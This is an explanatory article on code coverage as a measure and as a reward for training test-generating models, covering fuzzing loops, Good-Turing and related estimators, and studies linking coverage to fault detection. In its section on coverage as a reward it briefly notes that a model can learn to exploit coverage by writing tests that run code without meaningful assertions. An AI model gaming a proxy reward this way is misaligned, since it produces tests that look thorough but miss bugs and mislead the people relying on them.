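# Code coverage as a reward for learned test generators: what fuzzing studies and training experiments show

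## How coverage is measured and why it became a stand-in for finding bugs

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests executes, as a number or share of its functions, lines, or jumps between stretches of code. Programmers use it to find code that their tests miss. Researchers use it to compare fuzzers, which run a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes or other errors. More recently, developers have used it as a reward when training models to write tests, scoring each test by how much code it runs.

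Testers want to find bugs, but nobody knows how many bugs a program contains, so they use coverage as a stand-in because anyone can measure it on almost any program. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the only obvious way to judge a test suite would be to check it against a list of every fault in the program, and anyone with such a list would have no need to test.

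### Lines, branches and edges

The function below sets the price of a museum ticket. The full price is 20, visitors aged 65 or over should pay 10, and members pay 5 whatever their age. Line 3 contains a mistake.

```c
1   int ticket_price(int age, int member) {
2       int price = 20;
3       if (age > 65) {        /* should be: age >= 65 */
4           price = 10;
5       }
6       if (member) {
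7           price = 5;
8       }
9       return price;
10  }
```

Line coverage is the percentage of executable lines that run at least once. A test with a member aged 70 makes both conditions true, so it runs every line and reaches 100%, but it leaves untested what happens when either condition is false. Branch coverage is the percentage of decision outcomes that occur at least once. This test covers two of the four outcomes, or 50%. Adding a test with a non-member aged 30 covers the other two and raises branch coverage to 100%.

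A line can also count as covered when only part of it has run. *Source-based Code Coverage*, part of the manual for the widely used C compiler Clang, gives the example of a line that returns "x || y && z", where the program may skip part of the expression.

Edge coverage is measured by dividing the program into blocks, each a run of instructions without a jump in the middle, and counting the transitions between them, called edges. The ticket function has six edges connecting five blocks: the opening with the age check (A), line 4 (B), the membership check (C), line 7 (D) and the return (E). The input for the member aged 70 follows the path A–B–C–D–E and uses four edges, while the input for the non-member aged 30 follows A–C–E and uses the other two. Full edge coverage and full branch coverage are equivalent here, and the fuzzing literature often uses the two names interchangeably.

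Fuzzers need this measurement on every run, so it has to be fast. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes the method used by American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the older fuzzer on which AFL++ builds. The compiler gives each block a random number. At every jump, the program combines the numbers of the block it leaves and the block it enters, uses the result to pick a slot in a 64-kilobyte table, and adds one to that slot. Edges preserve some information about order that a list of blocks would lose: the routes A–B–C–D–E and A–B–D–C–E visit the same blocks along different edges. AFL also sorts the counts into coarse ranges, so a block running twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop running 48 times instead of 47 does not. Different edges sometimes share a slot (about 7% of them in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000), so AFL's count is somewhat low on large programs.

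### The coverage-guided fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses these measurements to choose which inputs to build on. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the documentation of a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, sets out the usual cycle:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its corpus. At the start this is the seed corpus, a collection of sample inputs such as small image files for a graphics library.
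2. It mutates the input, for instance by changing a byte, deleting a few bytes or splicing two inputs together.
3. It runs the target on the result. A short function, the harness, passes the bytes to the code under test.
4. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the corpus. If not, it usually throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes or a sanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it.

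A sanitizer is a check that the compiler adds to a program. AddressSanitizer, for example, reports reads and writes outside the memory the program has reserved.

Keeping the inputs that reach new code breaks one very unlikely discovery into several likelier ones. Suppose a program fails only on the text "bad!" and checks the characters one after another. Four random bytes match that text about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a fuzzer that already has "bood" in its corpus only has to change the second character to "a" to pass the next check. If each mutation replaces one of the four characters with one of 256 values, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, and about 700 mutations give an even chance of success. The fuzzer then keeps "baod" because it passes one more check, and mutates it in turn. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, the notes of a university testing course, puts the total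 at some thousands of mutations.

LLVM's example run of libFuzzer on a similar toy program, which crashes on "HI!", supports this. Starting from an empty corpus, libFuzzer reached new code on its 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs, and found the crash soon afterwards.

AFL's developer also tried the idea on a real program, GNU patch, starting from a dummy text file. Over a comparable number of rounds, fuzzing reached 265 edges without feedback, 1,130 with block coverage as the guide, 2,070 with edge coverage, and 2,597 with edges plus counts. In a second experiment, which used only simple sequential mutations, the version with edges plus counts found one crash and the others found none. These results are good evidence that coverage feedback helps a fuzzer reach code, but one crash in one program is very weak evidence that it helps find bugs.

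### From running a fault to noticing it

A test cannot find a bug in code it does not run, but it can run the code and still miss the bug. Groce and colleagues quote testers' usual description of coverage as "necessary but not sufficient". Lecture notes from George Mason University list the other conditions a test must meet before anyone observes a failure, and the ticket function illustrates each of them.

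- **Reach.** The test must run the faulty code. Every call to the function runs line 3, so this part is easy.
- **Trigger.** The fault must put the program into a wrong state. Only one age does so. At 65, the price stays at 20 when it should drop to 10.
- **Propagate.** The wrong state must affect an output or the final state. If the visitor aged 65 is a member, line 7 overwrites the wrong price with 5, which happens to be the correct answer.
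- **Detect.** Something must notice that the result is wrong. A test that demands exactly 10 will fail, as it should. A test that only asks for a price above zero will pass.

The two earlier tests, a member aged 70 and a non-member aged 30, cover every line, branch and edge. Both return the right price, so the suite passes and the bug remains. A non-member aged 65 takes the same edges as a non-member aged 30, so a fuzzer that already has the younger visitor's input in its corpus would discard the older visitor's input because it adds no new coverage.

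An oracle is whatever decides that a run went wrong. It may be an assertion in a test, a sanitizer, or a second program that does the same job correctly. Groce and colleagues note that an oracle for crashes can be trivial to build, while one for full correctness can be very hard. They suggest that the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another that works. Most fuzzing relies on crashes and sanitizers. Neither would catch the museum ticket error, because charging 20 instead of 10 violates no rule about memory.

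Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how often a fault reached by a test corrupts the program's data, and how often the error lasts until the test ends. They inserted 43,577 small artificial faults, one at a time, into ten open-source Java projects and analysed more than 1.1 million runs in which one of the projects' own tests reached the fault. They compared the program's data with that of the unaltered program when the faulty method ended and again when the test ended. Depending on the project, between 64.3% and 94.1% of the runs had wrong data when the method ended. Of those, between 84.9% and 92.6% still had wrong data when the test ended.

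Far fewer runs ended in a failing test. Of the runs that reached a fault, between 22.0% and 67.2% failed, depending on the project. The lowest figure was for jline-reader, where 74.8% of the runs ended with an error visible from the test code. Tests there missed faults mainly because no assertion checked the damaged data. The faults that developers leave in finished software are probably harder to trigger than these, since a fault that disrupts the program on nearly every run tends to be found early.

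### Mutants

The artificial faults in that experiment are mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails when run on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. In an example from The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis*, two assertions killed three of the seven mutants of a function that computes greatest common divisors, a score of 43%.

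Unlike coverage, the mutation score depends on the oracle. The Fuzzing Book also tests a function that classifies triangles, first with assertions that check for the exact answer and then with weaker ones, most of which check only that the answer is not "Equilateral". Coverage is the same with both sets of assertions. But when the book changes the function to return nothing for one kind of isosceles triangle, only the exact assertions catch the change.

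One natural mutant of the ticket function replaces ">" with ">=" on line 3. The two-test suite passes on both the original and this mutant, so the mutant survives and the mutation score drops. To kill it, a tester must try a non-member aged 65, and working out the right price for that test shows that the mutant is correct and the original is wrong. Getting this extra information takes more computation, because the tester has to run the suite on many altered copies of the program instead of on one program.

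### Coverage as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and produces an output. A scoring procedure gives the output a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable, and the cycle repeats. For a test generator, the task is a program to test, and the output may be an input for a fuzzer or test code with its own assertions.

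Several of the training experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. It samples a group of outputs for the same task, 64 of them in the original work, and judges each against the others. In its plainest form the calculation is:

advantage of an output = its reward − the average reward of its group

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes four test suites for the ticket function, and they reach 50%, 75%, 75% and 100% branch coverage. The average is 75%, so the advantages are −25, 0, 0 and +25 percentage points, and the last suite becomes more probable while the first becomes less probable.

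The original method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this step because it gives extra weight to questions that are far too easy or far too hard. When coverage is the reward, the division also means that a small gain in coverage can produce as large an update as a big one. For example, a group with seven suites at 90% and one at 91% gets the same advantages as a group with seven at 10% and one at 90%.

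Rewarding the real goal would mean giving 1 to a suite that exposes the bug and 0 to any other. Unless one of the four suites includes a non-member aged 65 and the right expected price, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that a group provides no signal because its outputs all succeed or all fail. It is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is each output's probability of success and *G* is the number of outputs in the group. For a bug that one output in a thousand exposes, a group of eight provides no signal 99.2% of the time. A group would need about 700 outputs for an even chance of at least one success.

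Coverage avoids this difficulty as long as the outputs in a group differ in how much code they reach. It then serves as a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training raises in place of the goal of finding bugs. A test suite that gets halfway through a program earns a higher reward than one that stops at the first check, so the model can learn long before it finds a bug. The compiler inserts the measuring code automatically, and one run of the tests produces the score without anyone having to know whether the program has bugs or where they are.

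People who evaluate fuzzers started using coverage for much the same reason. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme (2022) asks how to tell which fuzzer is better when none of them finds any bugs in a program. The usual answer is to compare coverage, and in Böhme's experiments the fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs. Training a model to generate tests poses the same problem, because programs with no known bugs provide no bug-finding signal to learn from.

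*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software and finds a similar trade-off throughout. Rewards that come from compiling and testing code reflect its behaviour faithfully but are often sparse or computationally demanding, while denser proxies are easier to learn from but can diverge from what the designer wanted. The review classes coverage as a signal for exploration, separate from signals of correctness. On the ticket function, for example, a coverage reward gives the same score to a test with a non-member aged 30 and a test with a non-member aged 65, and deleting the assertion from either test would not change its score. A model can learn to exploit this.

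## Statistical theory of why coverage growth slows and what it says about undiscovered bugs

A fuzzer finds new code quickly at first, then less and less often. Its user has to decide when to stop, often knowing only that the coverage curve is flattening and that the fuzzer has found no crashes. Most of the theory for inferring remaining bugs from such a curve comes from ecology.

*STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecological survey. Ecologists who want to know how many insect species live in a rainforest cannot catch every insect, so they catch a sample, count how often each species turns up, and estimate how many they missed. In fuzzing, each generated input is one captured insect, and the species are whatever the tester hopes to discover, such as branches, paths, killed mutants or bugs. Unlike an insect, an input can belong to many species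 at once, because a single run usually covers many branches.

Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already in the sample carry almost all the available information about the species still missing. If many branches have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. If every known branch has turned up thousands of times, there are probably few left that this fuzzer can reach easily.

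### The chance that the next input finds something new

The Good-Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. Suppose a fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and an input reaches branch *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. After *n* inputs, the chance that the branch is still undiscovered is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of new branches on the next input is therefore

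U(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody knows the individual probabilities, but a fuzzer can count *f*₁, the number of branches that exactly one input has reached. That input could be any of the *n*, so the expected count is

E[*f*₁] = Σ *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by *n* gives the formula for U(*n*), except that the exponent is *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which makes a negligible difference after many inputs. So *f*₁/*n* estimates the number of new branches per input. We can get the same result by supposing that any one of the *n* inputs came last. That input would have added exactly the branches that no other input reached. These branches total *f*₁ over all *n* inputs, an average of *f*₁/*n* per input.

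For example, if 12 branches have a count of one after 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 12/10,000 = 0.0012. At that rate, it would take about 833 more inputs on average to reach the next new branch.

Böhme tried the estimator on a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. The species were paths, and each input follows exactly one. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been seen exactly once, so AFL could expect a new path every 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, 95 paths had been seen exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. AFL's own display suggested that discovery was speeding up, because the time it showed since the last new path was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours.

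### Why coverage curves flatten

The expected number of branches a fuzzer has found after *n* inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all branches, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that an input reaches branch *i*. The shape of the coverage curve depends on how much these probabilities differ. For example, two imaginary programs might have 600 branches each. In program A, an input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching any given branch. In program B, the chance is 1 in 10 for each of 100 branches, 1 in 100 for each of another 100, and so on down to 1 in a million.

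| Inputs | Branches found in A | Branches found in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 379 | 274 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 374 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 473 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 563 |

Program A has no branches left to find after 10,000 inputs. In program B, each tenfold increase in inputs adds about 100 branches or slightly fewer, so a gain that first took 9,000 inputs later takes 90,000 and then 900,000. B's curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, but on an ordinary time axis it seems to have levelled off at 100,000 inputs, when 127 branches are still uncovered.

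Real programs look much more like B. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) plotted coverage against the logarithm of time for week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 open-source programs. It found a ceiling for only one program, jsoncpp. For 22 of the others, coverage followed a straight line throughout. These campaigns started from ordinary seed files, and the paper notes that campaigns starting from a corpus built up over years of fuzzing might reach a ceiling.

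### Bugs that outlast the coverage curve

A bug is a species whose probability is the chance of reaching the faulty code multiplied by the chance of triggering the fault once there. If one input in 1,000 reaches a branch and one in 100,000 of those triggers a fault in it, the bug shows up on average once in 100 million inputs. The fuzzer will almost certainly have covered the branch after 10,000 inputs, and from then on the branch adds nothing more to coverage. The chance that the fuzzer has found the bug is about 1% after a million inputs, 10% after 10 million and 63% after 100 million.

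The ticket function is a small example of this. A fuzzer that picks ages evenly from 0 to 99 and makes half the visitors members will usually cover all six edges within a few inputs, but only one input in 200 is a non-member aged 65.

If a program has many such bugs, some harder to trigger than others, fuzzing can therefore keep finding new ones long after the coverage curve has flattened. If most bugs instead cause a crash whenever their line runs, the curves for coverage and bugs found will flatten together. Both cases are consistent with the theory, and only measurements from long campaigns can show which is more common.

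### The exponential cost of further discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly returns diminish. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, libFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. They then estimated what more machines would have found by rescaling the recorded times, treating a six-hour run, for example, as a 45-minute run on eight machines. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so in practice more machines would be needed.

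With libFuzzer, each doubling of machines added a roughly constant number of new edges and of programs that crashed, so finding a fixed number of further bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. In a suite of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, run on 1 to 256 machines, a linear fit to the number of doublings explained 98.6% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. AFL scaled no better, and on three of six programs its corpus grew by less with each doubling than a straight line would predict.

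Rediscovering the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes would have taken 512 machines less than a minute.

Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern in a simple simulation. For each species, they drew a number X uniformly between 0 and 32 and set the chance that one machine finds the species in the available time to 2^−X. X is then roughly the number of times the machines must be doubled to make discovery likely. With a thousand species spread evenly over 32 doublings, each doubling makes about 31 more of them likely to be found. For a single species, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it until that chance is high. Finding more species takes exponentially more machines because the species vary widely in difficulty, so the law fails if all species are equally likely or only one is left.

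The evidence is stronger for coverage than for bugs. Each program in the 25-program suite has only one known vulnerability, so the straight line shows how difficulty varies between programs and gives little evidence of how much fuzzing it takes to find a second or tenth bug in the same program. The measurements on the largest set, 263 programs, span only three doublings, too short a range to rule out other curves that flatten. Böhme and Falk also removed the seed files from that set, because libFuzzer stopped finding anything new soon after the start when it used them.

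The law also assumes that the fuzzer doesn't change. Cornelius Aschermann, a researcher whose reaction the paper prints, replied that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Training a test generator is an attempt to do this. For instance, a model that learns to write valid image files is more likely to reach each branch behind the file-format checks.

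### What a campaign without crashes shows

Residual risk is the probability that the next input exposes a bug when none has appeared so far. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how it relates to coverage:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of any new discovery ≤ expected number of new discoveries

The first step holds only if a bug in code that is already covered counts as a discovery. The second step matters because one input can reach many new branches at once. Suppose one input reached all 12 rare branches in the earlier example and no other input reached any of them. The estimate would still be 0.0012 new branches per input, but only one input in 10,000 reached anything new, so the chance of a discovery would be closer to 0.0001.

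Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that reached at least one branch no other input reached, and divide that by *n*. They tested this on eight programs with the fuzzer's coverage feedback switched off, so that the inputs were independent. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 stretches of code were each reached by only one input, but just 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When the fuzzer ran the same number of new inputs, 58 of them reached new code, so the usual Good-Turing count of 425 was about seven times too high.

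The error makes testers keep testing for too long. On the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The new estimate fell below that level 20 minutes later, while the Good-Turing estimate was still above it after 24 hours.

Even a good estimate of the chance of new coverage is a poor guide to the chance of finding a new bug. Lee and Böhme also ran four programs in which a day of fuzzing finds several distinct crashes, and compared the estimates with the chance of hitting a crash not yet found. The average relative error of the Good-Turing estimate ranged from 124 to 3,557 across the programs. The error of their own estimate ranged from 39 to 348, so it put the chance dozens to hundreds of times too high. These figures are rough because they are based on four to six crashes per program and on when each crash first appeared.

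If *n* independent inputs produce no crash, the chance of a crash on the next one is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This standard bound doesn't use coverage. If AFL's inputs on libjpeg-turbo had been independent, it would have put the risk after 24 hours below 1 in 40 million. The Good-Turing estimate, which uses path coverage, gave a much weaker bound of 1 in 1.3 million.

Both bounds apply only to crashes that the oracle can detect, on inputs that this fuzzer can generate. A low risk per input also does not mean the program is probably free of bugs. A fuzzer that runs thousands of inputs a second will soon find a one-in-40-million crash, and an attacker with a different fuzzer may find it sooner.

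Researchers have also begun to estimate risk from the errors themselves. Differential fuzzing looks for suspicious differences in a program's behaviour on similar inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) investigates using the differences seen so far to estimate the risk of finding a larger one.

### How much code is left to reach

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, and fuzzing researchers have used their formulas to estimate how much code a fuzzer could still reach. A common formula, called Chao1 or Chao2 depending on the kind of data, adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of species already found, where *f*₁ is the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. A simpler formula, the first-order jackknife, adds only *f*₁ to the number already found.

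Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run shows how much these estimates can change. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been seen only once and 70 only twice. The Chao formula gives a total of about 6,370, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of the paths. After 24 hours, the estimated total had dropped to about 5,200, and AFL seemed to have found 98%. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours.

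Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators of maximum coverage on six real programs and found that coverage often passed the predicted maximum. They call such estimates "false peaks", after the point a climber mistakes for the summit. On the video tool FFmpeg, AFL++ had covered 15,296 blocks after one day, and the estimates of the maximum ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week it had covered 22,555.

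The estimators did much better on five toy programs small enough for the fuzzer to reach everything it could. After large early errors, all but one came within 15% of the true total on average. The researchers also simulated campaigns on the six real programs by drawing at random from the recorded frequencies, which gave each program a known total. The best estimators came within 3% of it, but only once the campaign had run for between a hundredth and a tenth of the length needed to reach everything, and a tester on a real program can't tell when that has happened.

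Analysing the source code is an unreliable alternative. For most of the 138 projects checked, fuzzers had already covered more functions than Google's analysis tool listed as reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating large artificial programs whose reachable code is known, to check the estimators on programs of realistic size.

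### Adaptive bias

The Good-Turing derivation assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout the campaign. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because each input it adds to the corpus changes what it is likely to generate next. In the earlier example of a program that crashes on "bad!", random text passes the first two checks once in 65,536 tries. Once "bood" is in the corpus, mutations of it pass them once in 1,024 tries, or 64 times as often. An estimate that pools all the inputs so far gives too much weight to the early ones, which came from a distribution the fuzzer no longer uses. Researchers call this error adaptive bias.

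In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of statements after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to adaptive sampling. Most of the other forecasts in that run were within one percentage point of the actual coverage.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, ESEC/FSE 2021) addresses the problem for greybox, or coverage-guided, fuzzers. According to Lee and Böhme, the method relies on the fact that the distribution a fuzzer samples from changes only when the fuzzer adds an input to its corpus. One of the paper's estimators, Reset, counts only rare discoveries made since a recent addition. Another, Mean Local, makes a separate estimate for each input in the corpus and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

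Neither Reset nor Mean Local is accurate yet. When Lee and Böhme tested them on eight programs, Reset's estimates were too low on every one, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Mean Local's were too high by a factor of about 70, which fell to about 33 when they counted inputs instead of branches. Reset's error is more dangerous, because a tester who relied on it could stop while new discoveries are still common.

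Predicting coverage growth has been somewhat more successful. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) shuffle the order of inputs within many stretches of a campaign, which averages out the drift in each stretch. They estimate the rate of new coverage from the shuffled data and extend the trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes. On four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of the standard ecological method's. Their method predicts when coverage growth will slow to a given rate, but not how many bugs will be left by then.

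All of these papers are about fuzzers, but a model in training probably has the same problem. Each update changes the probability of every test the model might write, so pooling outputs from different stages of training mixes many distributions. The direction of the error is harder to predict for a model than for a fuzzer. Keeping a new input usually improves a fuzzer's chance of reaching more code, whereas an update that favours one kind of test may make a model's outputs more alike and less likely to reach new code.

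The problem does not arise while the model's parameters stay fixed, because repeated outputs for the same task are then independent draws from one distribution. The estimators apply directly to those outputs but need large samples. A GRPO group of 64 outputs is far too small to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching new code from no chance.

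## Studies of whether test suites with more coverage catch more faults

Rewarding a test generator for coverage assumes that test suites that run more code also tend to catch more faults. Researchers have checked this mostly on ordinary test suites, usually by taking a program with many existing tests, assembling a large number of suites from them, and measuring the coverage of each. They then plant faults in the program, count how many each suite catches, and calculate how strongly that count correlates with coverage. The planted faults are usually mutants, because few programs have enough known real faults for reliable statistics.

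Two studies presented at the same conference in 2014 seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Random suites from five Java programs

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs.

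Each suite received two scores. The raw score is the share of all mutants that the suite kills. The normalised score counts only mutants in lines that the suite runs, so it measures how well the suite checks the code it reaches. For example, a suite that runs half the program and kills 80% of the mutants there has a normalised score of 80% but a raw score of about 40%. Both scores leave out mutants that the developers' full suite fails to kill, on the assumption that these behave exactly like the original program. This removed up to 35% of the mutants.

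They compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the suites rank. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of suites in which the one with more coverage is also more effective, minus the share in which it is less effective. A τ of 0.9 means the two rankings agree on 95% of pairs. The table shows the results for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are mixed.

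| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (Microsoft documents) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness always fell. It was generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7 on their scale) with the raw effectiveness score and generally below 0.4 with the normalised score. Apache POI kept the strongest correlation, with a τ of 0.46 to 0.85 for the raw score, while Joda Time's dropped to about zero. The researchers concluded that coverage often seems to predict effectiveness largely because suites with high coverage contain more tests. They advised developers to use coverage to find untested code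 but not as a target.

Stricter kinds of coverage were no better at predicting how many faults a suite catches. The study also measured branch coverage (also called decision coverage) and modified condition coverage, which requires many combinations of the conditions inside each decision. All three kinds of coverage ranked the suites almost identically.

### One suite per project

In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) addressed the question developers usually face, which is whether their one test suite is good enough, rather than which of a thousand suites for the same program is best. They therefore collected 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of these 729 failed to build, timed out or had failing tests, which left 232 projects with figures for both statement coverage and mutants killed.

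Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch, block or path coverage did. For the developers' own suites, τ was 0.82 and R², the share of variation that the prediction explains, was 0.94. For suites written by Randoop, a random test generator, τ was 0.54 and R² was 0.72. Project size and complexity did not improve the prediction. Suite size correlated so closely with project size that the researchers left it out of the main model. When they used it in place of project size, it mattered only for branch coverage.

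The R² of 0.94 makes coverage look more informative than it is. The researchers forced their line through zero because a suite that covers no code kills no mutants. For such a line, R² compares its errors with those from predicting a score of zero for every project, which is easy to beat. Suppose two projects have 80% coverage, and their suites kill 60% and 80% of mutants. The line predicts 70% for both and gets an R² of 0.98, even though coverage does not show which suite is better. The τ of 0.82 does not have this problem.

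Coverage was also less useful for telling apart suites that already had high coverage. Among the 41 projects whose developers' suites had at least 80% statement coverage, τ fell to 0.46. Among the 14 Randoop suites that reached that level, it was 0.30.

The two 2014 studies are compatible because one compares test suites across projects and the other compares suites within a single project. A hundred tests may cover all of a small library and hardly any of a large database, so the number of tests is a poor guide when comparing projects. Coverage is a share of the program, so it already accounts for the program's size. Within a single project, adding tests usually adds coverage, so the effects of the two are much harder to separate.

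Both studies also rely on mutants, which biases their results towards coverage. Gopinath and colleagues found that the number of mutants in a project is almost proportional to its number of statements. A suite that runs half the statements can therefore kill at most about half the mutants, however good its assertions are. Groce and colleagues point out that nobody has shown real faults to be spread so evenly, so coverage may be less closely related to how many real faults a suite catches.

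In an earlier study of incomplete test suites for 15 Java and 11 C programs, *Comparing Non-adequate Test Suites using Coverage Criteria* (2013), Gligoric, Groce and colleagues found that branch coverage and a form of path coverage that ignores repeated loops best predicted mutation score. Kendall's τ between coverage and mutation score ranged from 0.452 to 0.757, depending on the kind of coverage and suite. But Inozemtseva and Holmes note that for the four large programs with hand-written tests, the number of tests alone predicted mutation score, with correlations of 0.585 to 0.958.

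### The dispute over suite size

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that researchers should not group random test suites by size. Gopinath and Holmes had taken opposing positions on coverage in 2014.

Part of their objection is practical. Developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests, and they can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check. Test generators don't draw independent random tests from a pool either. Randoop, for instance, builds longer tests out of earlier ones that worked.

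The rest of the drop in correlation when suite size is held fixed is statistical. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed also removes most of the variation in coverage, and a correlation depends on how much a quantity varies as well as on how much it matters. If size determined coverage completely, suites of the same size would all have the same coverage, and the correlation could not be calculated.

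An invented example gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each extra percentage point of coverage catches one more fault on average. Luck also moves each suite's count up or down, with a standard deviation of 3 faults. Suites of 10 tests cover about 30% of the code and suites of 100 tests about 70%, and within each size coverage has a standard deviation of 1 point. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between coverage and faults caught is then

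*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + 3²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of coverage. In an equal mix of both sizes, *s* is about 20 and the correlation is 0.99. Among suites of one size, *s* is 1 and the correlation is 0.32. Yet an extra point of coverage is worth one fault in both cases.

Now suppose, in the same example, that only the number of tests matters, so that suites of 10 catch about 30 faults and suites of 100 about 70, whatever their coverage. The correlation between coverage and faults caught would still be about 0.99 across both sizes together, but zero among suites of the same size. With 1,000 suites of each size, chance would rarely shift the result by more than 0.06, so a researcher could easily tell 0.32 from zero. A fall from a high correlation to a low but positive one is therefore no evidence that coverage is useless. Joda Time's fall to about zero is stronger evidence that it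 is, unless its suites of each size barely differed in coverage.

Chen and colleagues recommend using regression to estimate how many more faults a suite catches for a given rise in coverage, while controlling for suite size. In the example, the estimate would be one fault per point of coverage if coverage matters and zero if only size does. They also advise researchers to measure testing effort directly instead of counting tests, for instance by giving each test generator the same amount of time.

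Their paper raises another problem, which affects studies that use one real fault at a time. A suite either catches the fault or misses it, and a yes-or-no result can't correlate perfectly with a measure that varies smoothly. If the measure follows a bell curve and a share *p* of suites catches the fault, the highest possible correlation is

*r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area above it. The limit is 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when a tenth or nine-tenths do. For one fault in Closure, 23 of 6,068 tests catch it, so a random suite with a tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time. Even a perfect measure could then reach only 0.56, which a reader might mistake for a mediocre result. This problem does not affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

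### Choosing tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison that is closer to how a coverage reward works. They used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of faults from open-source Java projects with tests that expose them. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it added coverage. They did the same with mutants, keeping a test only if it killed a new one. They repeated the selection 100 times for each fault. For comparison, they calculated how often a random suite of the same size would catch the fault.

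Suites chosen by coverage caught more faults on average than random suites of the same size, which is good evidence that coverage has some value beyond adding tests. Until no remaining test added coverage, choosing tests by coverage also worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants killed.

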